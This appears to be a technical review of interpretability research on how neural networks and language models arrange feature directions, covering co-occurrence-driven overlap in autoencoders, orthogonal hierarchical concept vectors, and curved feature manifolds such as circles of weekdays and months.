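To see when a ReLU network uses each mechanism, Prieto and colleagues generated data with 12 features arranged in a cycle, like the months of the year. Each sample starts from a random position on the cycle, and features near that position are more likely to be active. With the default settings, the probability that a feature is active is about 0.95 at the chosen position, 0.12 a quarter of the way round, and almost zero on the opposite side. The researchers then trained autoencoders in 2 to 12 dimensions, with and without a ReLU.

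The linear autoencoder learned the main principal components at every size, as theory requires, and so arranged the features according to the cycle. The ReLU autoencoder did the same with fewer than six dimensions. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in antipodal pairs instead of a circle, and at 12 it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. The change came at six because 12 features make six antipodal pairs, which need six perpendicular axes. Results were similar for data built on a figure of eight and on a sphere, where the linear and ReLU autoencoders had similar Gram matrices in two and three dimensions but different ones in wider layers.

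The arrangement still depends on the data after the switch to antipodal pairs. Features on opposite sides of the cycle are almost never active together, so placing them in antipodal pairs causes the least interference, as in the original toy model.

About four of the 12 features are active in a typical sample, a much larger fraction than in text. Antipodal pairs work best when features are rarely active, so the width at which the circle disappears probably depends on this fraction.

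### Words from Wikipedia

For a more realistic test, Prieto and colleagues used text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed common function words, kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words, and divided the text into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each block became a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words appear in it. They used about 1.6 million blocks for training and 180,000 for validation. As in the original toy model, the features are known exactly, but here their correlations are realistic.

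In an autoencoder with 200 dimensions, a UMAP plot of the word directions shows distinct groups of verbs, personal names, sports terms and other categories. The groups are less distinct with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brings them back, as expected from the argument about squared weight. Two other mapping methods, t-SNE and PaCMAP, also show the groups. The plots show that related words lie near each other, but they don't measure how strong the effect is, and the categories come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with corrections by hand.

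The months give a clearer result because their order is known in advance. In the Wikipedia text, "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August". PCA of the 12 month columns in the data arranges the months in a circle, and PCA of their learned directions in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions gives the same circle. The days of the week form a circle in a second set of experiments on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Co-occurrence therefore accounts for the kind of calendar order that *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* presents as a puzzle, at least in autoencoders. A circle of months also need not be a two-dimensional feature, since 12 separate features with one direction each can form a circle. The same paper also describes networks that learn a circle from uncorrelated inputs, so co-occurrence is not the only possible cause.

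No two months had orthogonal directions, but a linear decoder still recovered the months from the hidden layer with an R² of 0.98, so they meet the paper's definition of linear superposition. For the score to be this high, the directions must differ outside the plane of the circle as well as within it, because two coordinates are not enough to recover which of 12 words are present when those words vary partly independently.

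Prieto and colleagues applied the same test, with a threshold of 0.5, to the whole vocabulary in an autoencoder with 800 dimensions. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 presumably missed the threshold with both decoders. So most of the words that the network recovers well depend on a non-linear readout, the mechanism emphasised in the packing view.

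We also can't conclude from the figure of 522 that correlations were necessary, because the R² scores of uncorrelated words could add up to 800, enough for 1,600 words to reach 0.5. A linear decoder can also undo overlap that is harmless but not helpful. To find out whether interference helps, the researchers had to compare a word's readout in context with its readout when no other word is present.

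### Readouts in and out of context

The readout for "Beatles" is more accurate when other words are also active, whereas interference that was pure noise would make it less accurate. Its R² on the validation data is above 0.5, but the corresponding score is close to zero when "Beatles" is the only active word. The surnames of the band members show the same pattern. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the context brings its readout closer to the correct value of 1.

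When related words appear without "Beatles", they still raise its readout, but the ReLU and negative bias suppress most of the false positives. Constructive interference and filtering work together on the same word, as they do in the pair with a cosine of 0.5.

"Christmas" is more frequent and has a longer direction, so the network can partly recover it without context, with a readout of 0.2. Context again improves the readout in 81% of samples, and the helpful words include "December" and "Day". The contributions of all 12 months nearly cancel, so a passage that mentions every month does not produce a false "Christmas". For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context such as "barometric" improves the readout in every validation sample.

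These comparisons are the most direct evidence for constructive interference because they measure an effect on the readout, not just a resemblance between two patterns. But they cover only a few chosen words. The counts of 522 and 4,073 show which decoder succeeds, but they don't show how many of the 10,000 words benefit from their context.

The network recovers "Beatles" largely by inferring it from other words, so it would mostly miss the word in an unrelated passage. The inference helps keep average error low on typical text, but it would be less useful to a later layer whose computation depended on whether that particular word had appeared.

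### What makes the structure stronger or weaker

Groups of words lose their ordered arrangement at different hidden-layer widths. Prieto and colleagues measured the total overlap within each of two groups, the months and the first ten Roman numerals. Both groups were arranged in order in narrow layers. As the layer widened, the months became nearly orthogonal first, while the numerals kept their order. The months appear more often, so the network gains more by giving them separate directions.

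The strength of this structure is therefore a poor guide to how well the network represents individual features. The UMAP plots still show semantic groups among words with an R² below 0.3. In the model with 200 dimensions, the science words divide further into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network recovers many of them only partly. Prieto and colleagues suggest that such words get their positions from the words they occur with, so the network learns roughly what kind of passage they belong to before it has room to represent each one accurately.

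The amount of structure also depends on how much text each block contains. Larger blocks contain more active words, but fewer principal components account for 95% of the variance in the data, so a linear decoder can reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. The choice of 20 lines or paragraphs per block therefore affects how much constructive interference appears, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of this setting.

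### From autoencoders to language models

Several aspects of these experiments make the result easier to obtain than it might be in a language model. One is that the encoder and decoder use the same directions (tied weights), so the inner product ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is both the overlap between two features and the interference between their readouts. As Shi and colleagues point out, if feature i has a separate readout direction vᵢ, the interference depends on ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩ instead. Training could then make the interference helpful without making the feature directions overlap in a meaningful way.

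Weight decay may limit this freedom. Among linear autoencoders that compute the same projection, the total squared weight is lowest when the encoder and decoder directions are identical (tied), so weight decay on both favours tying them. This argument does not directly apply to networks with a ReLU, and Prieto and colleagues leave untied autoencoders to future work. They also have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates. Shi and colleagues add that correlation alone does not determine the outcome, because features that often occur together may need to be separated or may benefit from being aligned, depending on the data and the training objective.

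The training task matters as well. An autoencoder has to reproduce its whole input, so anything that helps it infer a missing word lowers its loss. A language model predicts the next token and needs to preserve only what helps with that prediction. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer, 768-dimensional transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and its word directions also formed semantic groups and a circle of months. But it was trained to report, at each position, which of 16,000 vocabulary items had appeared so far, so it was still reconstructing a list of words. The experiment shows that the geometry also appears in a different architecture, but it doesn't show that next-token prediction produces it.

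Evidence from an actual language model is less favourable. Researchers found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One of them reports, in a comment on *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, that grouping the model's SAE features by the cosine of their decoder directions led to the circles, but grouping them by how often they were active together gave no interesting clusters. If overlap were simply a record of joint activity, the two methods should have found similar groups.

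This is weak evidence against the co-occurrence view, because joint activity means different things in the two settings. Two words can often appear in the same passage even if their SAE features are never active on the same token, and the penalty in SAE training discourages several entries from being active at once. But it does show that we must specify what "together" means in a language model before testing the view there.

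A test would also need to separate helpful interference from harmful interference. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note from Anthropic, separates them for the connections in a one-layer transformer by removing a connection and measuring how the loss changes. One large connection makes the token "utions" more likely after "IN", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection only does harm. The connections with the greatest effect on the output were overwhelmingly helpful. These measurements concern weights between parts of the model, not angles between feature directions, so they don't show how much of the overlap in a language model is constructive.

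## Hierarchies as shared components plus orthogonal refinements

In the co-occurrence view, overlap helps a network recover its features. Park and colleagues explain meaningful overlap differently in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the last step of a language model, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next word, and work out how concept vectors must be arranged if the model can change one concept without disturbing others. For example, making an animal word more likely should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, because the change would then represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". They conclude that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement orthogonal to it. "Mammal" and "bird" then overlap because both vectors contain the "animal" vector.

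### The causal inner product

The argument needs a definition of concepts that can vary independently, which Park and colleagues give in their earlier paper on the linear representation hypothesis. They treat a concept as a hidden variable that depends on the text so far and affects the next word. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. For example, English–French and male–female are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

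Each such concept has two directions in the last step. One is the difference between the vectors for two words that are alike except for the concept, such as "queen" minus "king". The other is the change to the vector for the text so far that makes one value more likely, such as the change from "He is the" to "She is the". These directions can differ in the model's own coordinates. Park and colleagues prove that they coincide under a causal inner product, one that makes separable concepts orthogonal, if there are enough separable concepts to span the space. A researcher can then find a direction by comparing words and use the same direction to change the output.

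Finding a causal inner product directly would require reliable directions for a very large number of concepts. Whitening avoids this with an assumption about words picked at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that such a word is French barely helps predict whether it refers to a man or a woman, so the readings along the two concepts' directions should be uncorrelated. After whitening, the covariance between the readings along directions a and b is the inner product a·b, so uncorrelated readings mean orthogonal directions. The assumption could fail for running text, for example if French texts were mostly about men.

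### Concept vectors with a length

"Animal" has no natural opposite to form a contrast like "king" and "queen", so Park and colleagues define it by the set of words that have the attribute. One concept is subordinate to another if the other's set contains all its words, as the set for "animal" contains all the words for "mammal". A contrast such as mammal against bird is subordinate to "animal" because both mammals and birds are animals. Dog against eagle is not subordinate to mammal against bird, because dog falls under mammal and eagle falls under bird, rather than both falling under the same one.

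A direction represents "animal" if, in every context, adding it to the vector for the text so far makes animal words more likely without changing any concept that is causally separable from "animal" or subordinate to it.

This is a strict condition. Write g(y) for the whitened vector of word y and ℓ for the matching vector of the text so far. The log odds of word y₁ against word y₀ are ℓ·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)), so adding a vector v changes them by

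v·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)),

whatever the text is. Dog against cat is subordinate to "animal", so the animal direction must have the same inner product with both words. The same argument covers any two animal words and any two words that are not animals. All animal words therefore have one reading along the direction, and all other words have another. In the exact theory, "cat" is precisely as much an animal as "dog".

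Moving the origin sets the reading for non-animals to zero. Park and colleagues then use the reading for animals, measured along a direction of length 1, as the length of the concept vector. Sums such as "animal plus a refinement" are undefined without this length, because a direction alone doesn't specify one. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to meet the condition only approximately, with readings scattered around the two values.

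### Why the refinement is orthogonal

Writing v with a subscript for each concept vector, the hierarchical orthogonality theorem states that

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0,

and likewise for any concept and a narrower one under it. Subtracting the same equation for "bird" gives

v_animal · (v_mammal − v_bird) = 0.

Contrasts at different levels are orthogonal too, so animal minus plant is orthogonal to mammal minus bird.

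The proof uses the readings of words along v_mammal − v_animal. Words outside "animal" have a reading of zero, mammals share one value, and other animals share a lower one. Adding this vector to the text's vector therefore shifts the odds between mammals and other animals without changing the odds within either group. Park and colleagues take it as the direction for that contrast. Since the contrast is subordinate to "animal", adding v_animal must not change the odds between mammals and other animals, so v_animal and v_mammal − v_animal are orthogonal under the causal inner product.

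That last step goes beyond the original definition of a causal inner product, which covers only causally separable concepts. "Mammal against other animals" is not causally separable from "animal", because every mammal is an animal. The condition on readings does not guarantee the right angle by itself. The theorem therefore depends on the same inner product also working for subordinate concepts, and whether whitening provides such an inner product has to be measured.

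If the theorem holds, Pythagoras gives

‖v_mammal‖² = ‖v_animal‖² + ‖v_mammal − v_animal‖²,

so narrower concepts have longer vectors. It also makes successive refinements orthogonal. The squared distance from "animal" to "dog" is ‖v_dog‖² − ‖v_animal‖², which equals the squared distance from "animal" to "mammal" plus the squared distance from "mammal" to "dog". The two steps therefore meet at a right angle. The vector for "dog" is then a sum of mutually orthogonal pieces, one for each level of the hierarchy.

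### A small hierarchy in four dimensions

Suppose "animal" has length 2, and the refinements for "mammal", "bird" and "dog" are orthogonal to each other and have length 1:

- animal = (2, 0, 0, 0)
- mammal = (2, 1, 0, 0)
- bird = (2, 0, 1, 0)
- dog = (2, 1, 0, 1)

The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have an inner product of 4 and each has length √5, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Their difference, (0, 1, −1, 0), is exactly orthogonal to "animal". Concepts can therefore overlap strongly while the levels of the hierarchy are exactly orthogonal, and a researcher who looked only at the cosine would miss this orthogonality.

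The cosines also decrease with distance in the tree. "Dog" has a cosine of 0.91 with "mammal", 0.82 with "animal" and 0.73 with "bird". But their size depends on the length of the shared part relative to the refinements. If "animal" had length 1 instead of 2, the cosine between "mammal" and "bird" would fall to 0.5.

This example also assumes that the refinements of "mammal" and "bird" are orthogonal to each other, which the theorem does not imply. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about −0.30 between the refinements of sibling concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. With that value, the cosine between "mammal" and "bird" in the example would be 0.74. We should expect some negative overlap if a parent's vector is close to the average of its children's vectors, because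 the refinements then add up to nearly zero. For example, four refinements of equal length that add up to exactly zero have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3.

Park and colleagues suggest that a sparse autoencoder may have trouble separating "animal", "mammal" and "bird" because their vectors are so close together. A dictionary containing "animal" and the refinements "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would describe the same concepts with directions that are easier to separate.

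### Categories as simplices

Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, by the convex hull of their concept vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. They prove that this shape is a simplex (a triangle for three alternatives, a tetrahedron for four) if the alternatives exclude each other and the model can give them any combination of probabilities.

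The case of three alternatives shows why. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along it to make "fish" more likely would also change the odds of mammal against bird. If they form a triangle, moving towards "fish" in the triangle's plane, perpendicular to the side joining mammal and bird, makes "fish" more likely without changing those odds. The argument extends to larger categories by adding alternatives one at a time.

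The orthogonality theorem implies that the simplex for the kinds of animal is perpendicular to the vector for "animal". A hierarchy is therefore represented by a collection of simplices in mutually orthogonal subspaces, with one simplex for each branching.

Park and colleagues propose that this partly explains the regular shapes in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The resemblance is limited, though, because triangles in the toy model came from representing three interchangeable features in only two dimensions, whereas three alternatives under "animal" form a triangle even when there are plenty of dimensions. The shape is also a weak prediction, since almost any four vectors in a high-dimensional space are the corners of some tetrahedron. A stronger prediction is that the simplex is orthogonal to the parent.

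### Measurements in Gemma and LLaMA

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, whose vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They took their concepts from WordNet. For each concept, they collected every word below it in the hierarchy, added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept the concept if at least 50 of these words were in the vocabulary. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. When a concept had several parents in WordNet, they used only one.

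They estimated each concept vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for a direction along which a group of points is far from the rest but tightly bunched. If the whitened vectors of a concept's words have mean μ and covariance matrix S, the estimate is

v = (u·μ)u, where u = S⁺μ / ‖S⁺μ‖

and S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of S. The mean μ would be a simpler estimate, but the words' readings along it vary more. Because a concept can have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, Park and colleagues estimated S with a shrinkage method, which pulls an unreliable covariance matrix towards a simpler one.

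To check that such vectors exist, they fitted each one to 70% of the concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a value of 1 for words that have the attribute and 0 for words that do not. The held-out words scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0.

Random words are an easy comparison, however, because few are closely related to the concept. The theory also requires bird words to have a reading of zero along "mammal", since birds are as much non-mammals as plants are. But Park and colleagues note that their estimates are similar to the average of each concept's words. If "mammal" and "bird" overlap strongly, bird words must then have clearly positive readings along "mammal". In the four-dimensional example, the reading would be 4, compared with 5 for mammals. The exact theory allows both the overlap and the zero reading only if bird words lie far from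 the bird vector, for instance at (2, −4, 1, 0). The shared component that the theory predicts is therefore hard to reconcile with its requirement that each concept can change alone.

Concepts closer together in WordNet had vectors with higher cosines, and siblings overlapped substantially. Across the noun hierarchy, cosines were close to zero between a parent and its child's refinement, and between refinements at successive levels. The results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in the larger model LLaMA-3-8B. The orthogonality disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the word vectors without whitening them.

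*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that whitening makes almost all directions almost orthogonal, so it is disputed how much of this near-orthogonality the method would produce even from meaningless vectors. The cause of the hierarchical arrangement is also unsettled, because *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* derives a similar arrangement from word statistics alone.

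Park and colleagues tested the original argument more directly by adding a broad contrast, scaled to length 1, to the vector for the text so far. They then measured how the log odds changed for pairs of words on either side of that contrast and for pairs on either side of a narrower one. The values after ± are standard deviations over word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in its own log odds | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower log odds |
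|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 in log odds multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170, while a change of −0.06 leaves the average odds of a reptile against a mammal almost the same. The model therefore separates the levels on average, but not for every pair of words. A change of one standard deviation, 1.22, multiplies or divides the odds of a particular reptile against a particular mammal by more than three. That spread is ordinary for whitened vectors, since any direction of length 1 typically changes the log odds of two random words by about 1.4.

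The table's results also depend partly on how the vectors were fitted. Discriminant analysis favors directions along which all animal words have nearly the same value, and the vectors come from the full word lists, with none held out. A small average difference between mammals and reptiles is therefore partly a result of the method. And because the change in log odds is the same in every context, Park and colleagues could compute it from the vectors without running the model on any text. The table therefore tests the geometry of the last step, not whether a model changes its concepts this way while processing a sentence.

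### Concepts as lists of words

Defining a concept by its words makes "subordinate" precise, but it leaves out what the words have in common. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) objects that a list of members does not explain how concepts combine, and represents attributes instead, such as "has feathers" or "lays eggs". Each attribute m has a direction d_m. After a shift of the origin, a vector x has the attribute if x·d_m ≥ 0, which is true in half of the space. A concept is the region where the halves for its attributes intersect, so adding "can hunt" to the attributes of "bird" gives a smaller region inside the one for "bird".

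In this account, a narrow concept lies inside a broad one because it meets more conditions, and no directions need to be orthogonal. The account also allows a concept to have several parents, since one region can lie inside two others that only partly overlap, whereas Park and colleagues had to choose a single parent for each concept. Both accounts could hold, because attribute directions might themselves contain shared and orthogonal parts. But Xiong's tests depend on attribute labels that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produced for WordNet concepts, so they measure agreement with another language model's classification.

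Other researchers embed hierarchies in non-Euclidean spaces. Some use hyperbolic space, and *The Geometry of Meaning* (2025) uses a spacetime. But Park and colleagues found no connection between hyperbolic geometry and the hierarchies in the language models they studied.

### Earlier layers and longer names

Park and colleagues' theory applies only to a model's last step, where inner products determine word probabilities. Their whitening uses the vocabulary's vectors, and earlier layers have no equivalent set of vectors. Their word lists also exclude names that take several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

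Some of the geometry appears earlier. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* reports cosines, averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, of about 0.72 between parent and child and close to zero between the parent and the child's refinement. These values imply that a refinement is typically almost as long as its parent's vector. The shared component is thus smaller relative to the refinement than in the four-dimensional example, where "animal" is twice as long as each refinement.

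In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate layers and longer names, but asked instead whether a linear map can recover a concept's parent, such as Japan for Osaka, and whether the resulting directions can change the model's answer. Their data covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and included only relations the model answered correctly. They held out whole branches for testing. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

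For each level and subject area, they used eight examples to approximate the model's computation from child to parent with a linear map. They then ran a simplified version of the map backwards from the parent to get a direction in the child's activation space for each concept, such as "part of Japan". They identified the parent of a new name by choosing the direction with the largest inner product with the name's activation. To change the model's answer, they subtracted the true parent's direction from the activation and added another parent's direction.

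In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent in 52% of cases for research topics and up to 93% for organisations. The interventions made the new parent more likely than the true one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject. They made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan and classify the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but failed to make it classify LeBron James as a tennis player. Interventions based on the average activations of a parent's children succeeded in only 5% to 42% of cases. Qwen3 14B was harder to change. On the examples that all four tested models answered correctly, interventions on organisms worked only 12% of the time in Qwen3 14B, although the directions still identified 80% of parents.

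The maps performed best when Sakata and colleagues limited them to about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models with 3,072 to 5,120. These dimensions differed between subjects. Maps fitted on one subject could often identify parents in another, but interventions with them mostly failed there. The hierarchies nevertheless had similar shapes across subjects. Sakata and colleagues compared these shapes with a topological measure, which is based on how points join into clusters and loops as the distance allowed between them grows. By this measure, two hierarchies differed by 1.88 on average, while a hierarchy and a set of nouns from ordinary text differed by 4.87.

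These experiments add to the evidence that models represent hierarchies linearly, and their interventions use real prompts. But the interventions replace one parent with another, such as India with Japan, and don't test whether a parent is orthogonal to its children's refinements. One could test this part of the theory by strengthening "Asia" in an intermediate layer and checking whether the odds of "Japan" against "China" stay the same.

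## Overlapping directions as samples of curved shapes

Park and colleagues treat "mammal" and "bird" as separate concepts whose vectors share a component. Quantities such as temperature, date and colour instead vary continuously. In the curved-shapes view, a network represents each of these quantities along a curve or surface called a feature manifold. Some groups of overlapping directions are then samples from one manifold, and their cosines depend on how far apart the samples are. On this view, researchers should study the whole shape instead of single directions.

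### Circles and simplices

If seven weekday directions are evenly spaced around a circle, their cosines fall from 0.62 between neighbouring days to −0.90 between days three apart. If the seven directions instead point to the corners of a simplex, where every corner is equally far from every other, all the cosines are −1/6. The average cosine is −1/6 in both cases because both sets of vectors sum to zero. Each vector has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with the total, so its inner products with the other six must average −1/6.

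Only the circle can represent an order, because swapping two days in the simplex changes none of the cosines. Seven days can go around a circle in 360 orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same, and only one is the calendar order.

The circle needs only two dimensions, while the simplex needs six, but the circle causes more interference, with a root-mean-square cosine of 0.65 compared with 0.17 for the simplex. If the only goal were to keep the days apart, the simplex would be better whenever six dimensions were available.

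The two shapes are also easy to confuse. For any order of the days, some projection of the simplex onto a plane puts the days on a circle in that order. A researcher who fits a projection to the calendar order can therefore find a circle even when the days form a simplex.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature needs several dimensions. They treat a feature as a function that maps each input on which it is active to a point in d dimensions. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits its coordinates into two parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. It is also reducible if, after such a split, the points are a mixture, in which some share of them lies in a lower-dimensional space, separate from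 the rest. A set of dog breeds with one direction per breed is a mixture. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition.

Points spread evenly and continuously around a circle are irreducible. Their coordinates are not independent, because knowing one leaves only two possible values for the other, and no straight line passes through more than two points of the circle. But seven exact points on a circle fail the strict definition, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data.

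Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility. Their separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates, in bits, at the rotation that minimizes it. Their mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The weekdays in GPT-2 have a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 48%, so even this example is only partly irreducible.

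The definition leads to a revised superposition hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of low-dimensional features that occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. Directions within one subspace can overlap heavily because they belong to the same feature. Small overlaps between subspaces still result from packing.

### Searching for circles with a sparse autoencoder

An SAE with only two entries for a circle has to use both on nearly every input. With more entries, it can spread them around the circle and activate only a few at a time. When Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a single circle, the sparsity penalty fell from 1.93 with two entries to about 1.27 with ten. When many entries are spread around a circle, neighbouring ones have similar directions, so grouping decoder directions by cosine similarity should bring together the entries for that circle.

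For each group, the researchers rebuilt the model's activations using only that group's entries and plotted the result with PCA. In an artificial test with two circles in perpendicular planes, the method recovered both almost exactly. They then sorted about 25,000 SAE entries from GPT-2 into 1,000 groups and looked at about 500 of the groups. One group showed the weekdays in order, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century.

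For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 entries to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine below 0.5. Seven directions evenly spaced on a circle would stay connected under this rule because neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, even though days three apart point in nearly opposite directions. The days of the week and the months again formed circles, with "winter" between December and January and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday.

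In GPT-2, the circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, which also set the radius of the circle, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Engels and colleagues found very few such shapes. Of the roughly 2,000 Mistral groups they inspected, only the weekdays and months looked clearly interesting. They could not tell whether such features are rare, whether the clustering missed them, or whether the other groups have meanings nobody recognised or shapes in more than two dimensions.

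Researchers also risk finding the shapes they look for. Earlier work on small networks trained for modular addition had made circles familiar, and a circle is much easier to recognise in a flat plot than a surface in five dimensions. The two indices partly address this risk because they do not depend on a person recognising a shape. When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by a combination of the indices, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A second way of combining the indices put the months 105th. Eight groups scored higher than the weekdays in the first ranking, so a high score does not show that a shape has a clear meaning.

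Newer methods find more non-linear structure. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that it is abundant in the language model Qwen 3.5, where five dimensions describe most learned units of one type well. The paper concludes that the dominant concepts are often roughly linear but the geometry around them is not. A second type of unit, whose design did not require low-dimensional structure, consistently used many dimensions. The number of low-dimensional shapes a researcher finds therefore depends partly on what the method requires.

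### Calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. GPT-2 solved 8 and 10, which is close to chance, so a model can have calendar circles without being able to do calendar arithmetic.

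The researchers fitted a linear probe to predict the day's position on a circle from the activation's first five principal components. They then moved the activation to the position of a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

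The probe alone is weak evidence for a circle because it was fitted to the calendar, and with five components it could find most of a calendar circle even if the days formed a simplex. A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it used the plane from the SAE clustering, which the researchers found without fitting anything to the calendar. A linear map within a plane cannot rearrange the points, so they must already have been in roughly calendar order there.

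The researchers measured the effect by subtracting the new answer's logit (the model's score for a word before conversion to a probability) from the original answer's. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58 with the probe's plane and −2.01 with the SAE plane. These averages correspond to the new answer being about 13 and 7 times as likely as the original. At layer 6, the same SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the same probe plane had almost no effect, at 0.03. The SAE plane thus seems to be a more stable part of the model's representation than the probe's plane, which was fitted at a single layer.

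Engels and colleagues also moved activations to points in the plane at many angles and distances from the centre. Mistral's answers suggested that the angle encodes the day. Moving an activation within the plane is therefore enough to change the answer, though these experiments don't show what calculation the later layers perform with it.

Showing that the circle is continuous is harder. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" lies towards Tuesday. This is consistent with a continuous circle of time, but a sum of separate Monday and Tuesday features would also fall between the two days. The midpoint of the straight line between neighbouring days is 90% as far from the centre as the days themselves, so the two explanations would be hard to tell apart in a noisy plot. Separate features can form a circle, as in the autoencoders Prieto and colleagues studied,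 where the circle of months came from 12 separate word features.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations of Llama 3.1 8B in small steps between the average activations for neighbouring ranges of a quantity, such as temperature. The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly along the temperature curve, which shows that the model responds sensibly to points between the averages. But small steps along most paths would change the output smoothly, so a comparison with a path that cuts across the curve would be a stronger test.

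### Distance along a curve

If directions are samples from a curve, their cosines should depend on the distances between the values they represent. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) state this as a theorem in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. For dates, the distance could be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year.

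They first assume that each value z has its own unit vector φ(z), which changes continuously with z. The vectors then form a shape with the same topology as the values, so a cycle of dates becomes a closed loop. They also assume that, for nearby values, the cosine between the vectors is a smooth function g of the squared distance d² between the values, and that it falls as the distance grows.

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. For nearby values, the cosine is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative, so

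‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d.

The length of each short step along the curve is therefore proportional to the distance between the values. Adding up the steps gives the theorem that the length of any path on the manifold equals the length of the matching path through the values times the same constant. On a circle of radius 1, for example, the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so the constant is 1 and distance along the circle equals the angle.

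Only cosines between close neighbours have to follow the rule. A curve may bend through many dimensions, so the cosine between distant points doesn't necessarily indicate how far apart they are along it. This bending can be useful because later layers start by taking weighted sums of the coordinates. If a quantity is represented along a straight line, any weighted sum rises or falls steadily with it, but along a curve the sum can peak in the middle. A later layer can then respond to mild temperatures, for example, but not to hot or cold ones.

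Modell and colleagues tested the theory by estimating distances along the curve from links between neighbouring points. For the twentieth-century years in GPT-2, the order along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years were further apart, so the distances were not proportional to the number of years. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the distances between the new values had a correlation of 0.99 with the distances along the curve. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

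For dates of the year in an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors, the correlation with ordinary calendar distance was 0.97. Colours fitted a circle of hues less well.

The order of the years is stronger evidence than the logarithmic scale, because the researchers adopted that scale after the ordinary one had failed. For dates and colours, they also had to keep only a few principal components, although the others often contained clear structure. Estimates of distance along a curve are also fragile, since a single wrong link between two distant parts creates a shortcut. These measurements are of activations, and Modell and colleagues only conjecture that an SAE's decoder directions trace the curve and that this explains much of the feature splitting in larger dictionaries.

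### What sparse autoencoders do to a manifold

Goodfire describes three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In compact capture, a few entries act as coordinates for the whole shape, and the same ones are active everywhere on it.
- In shattering, each entry covers its own small region, so different entries are active at different points.
- In dilution, several entries are active at each point, and they partly overlap with the entries active at other points.

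In compact capture, the coordinate directions can be orthogonal, so their decoder cosines may not show that they belong to the same shape. In shattering, entries for neighbouring regions can have high decoder cosines even though they are rarely active together.

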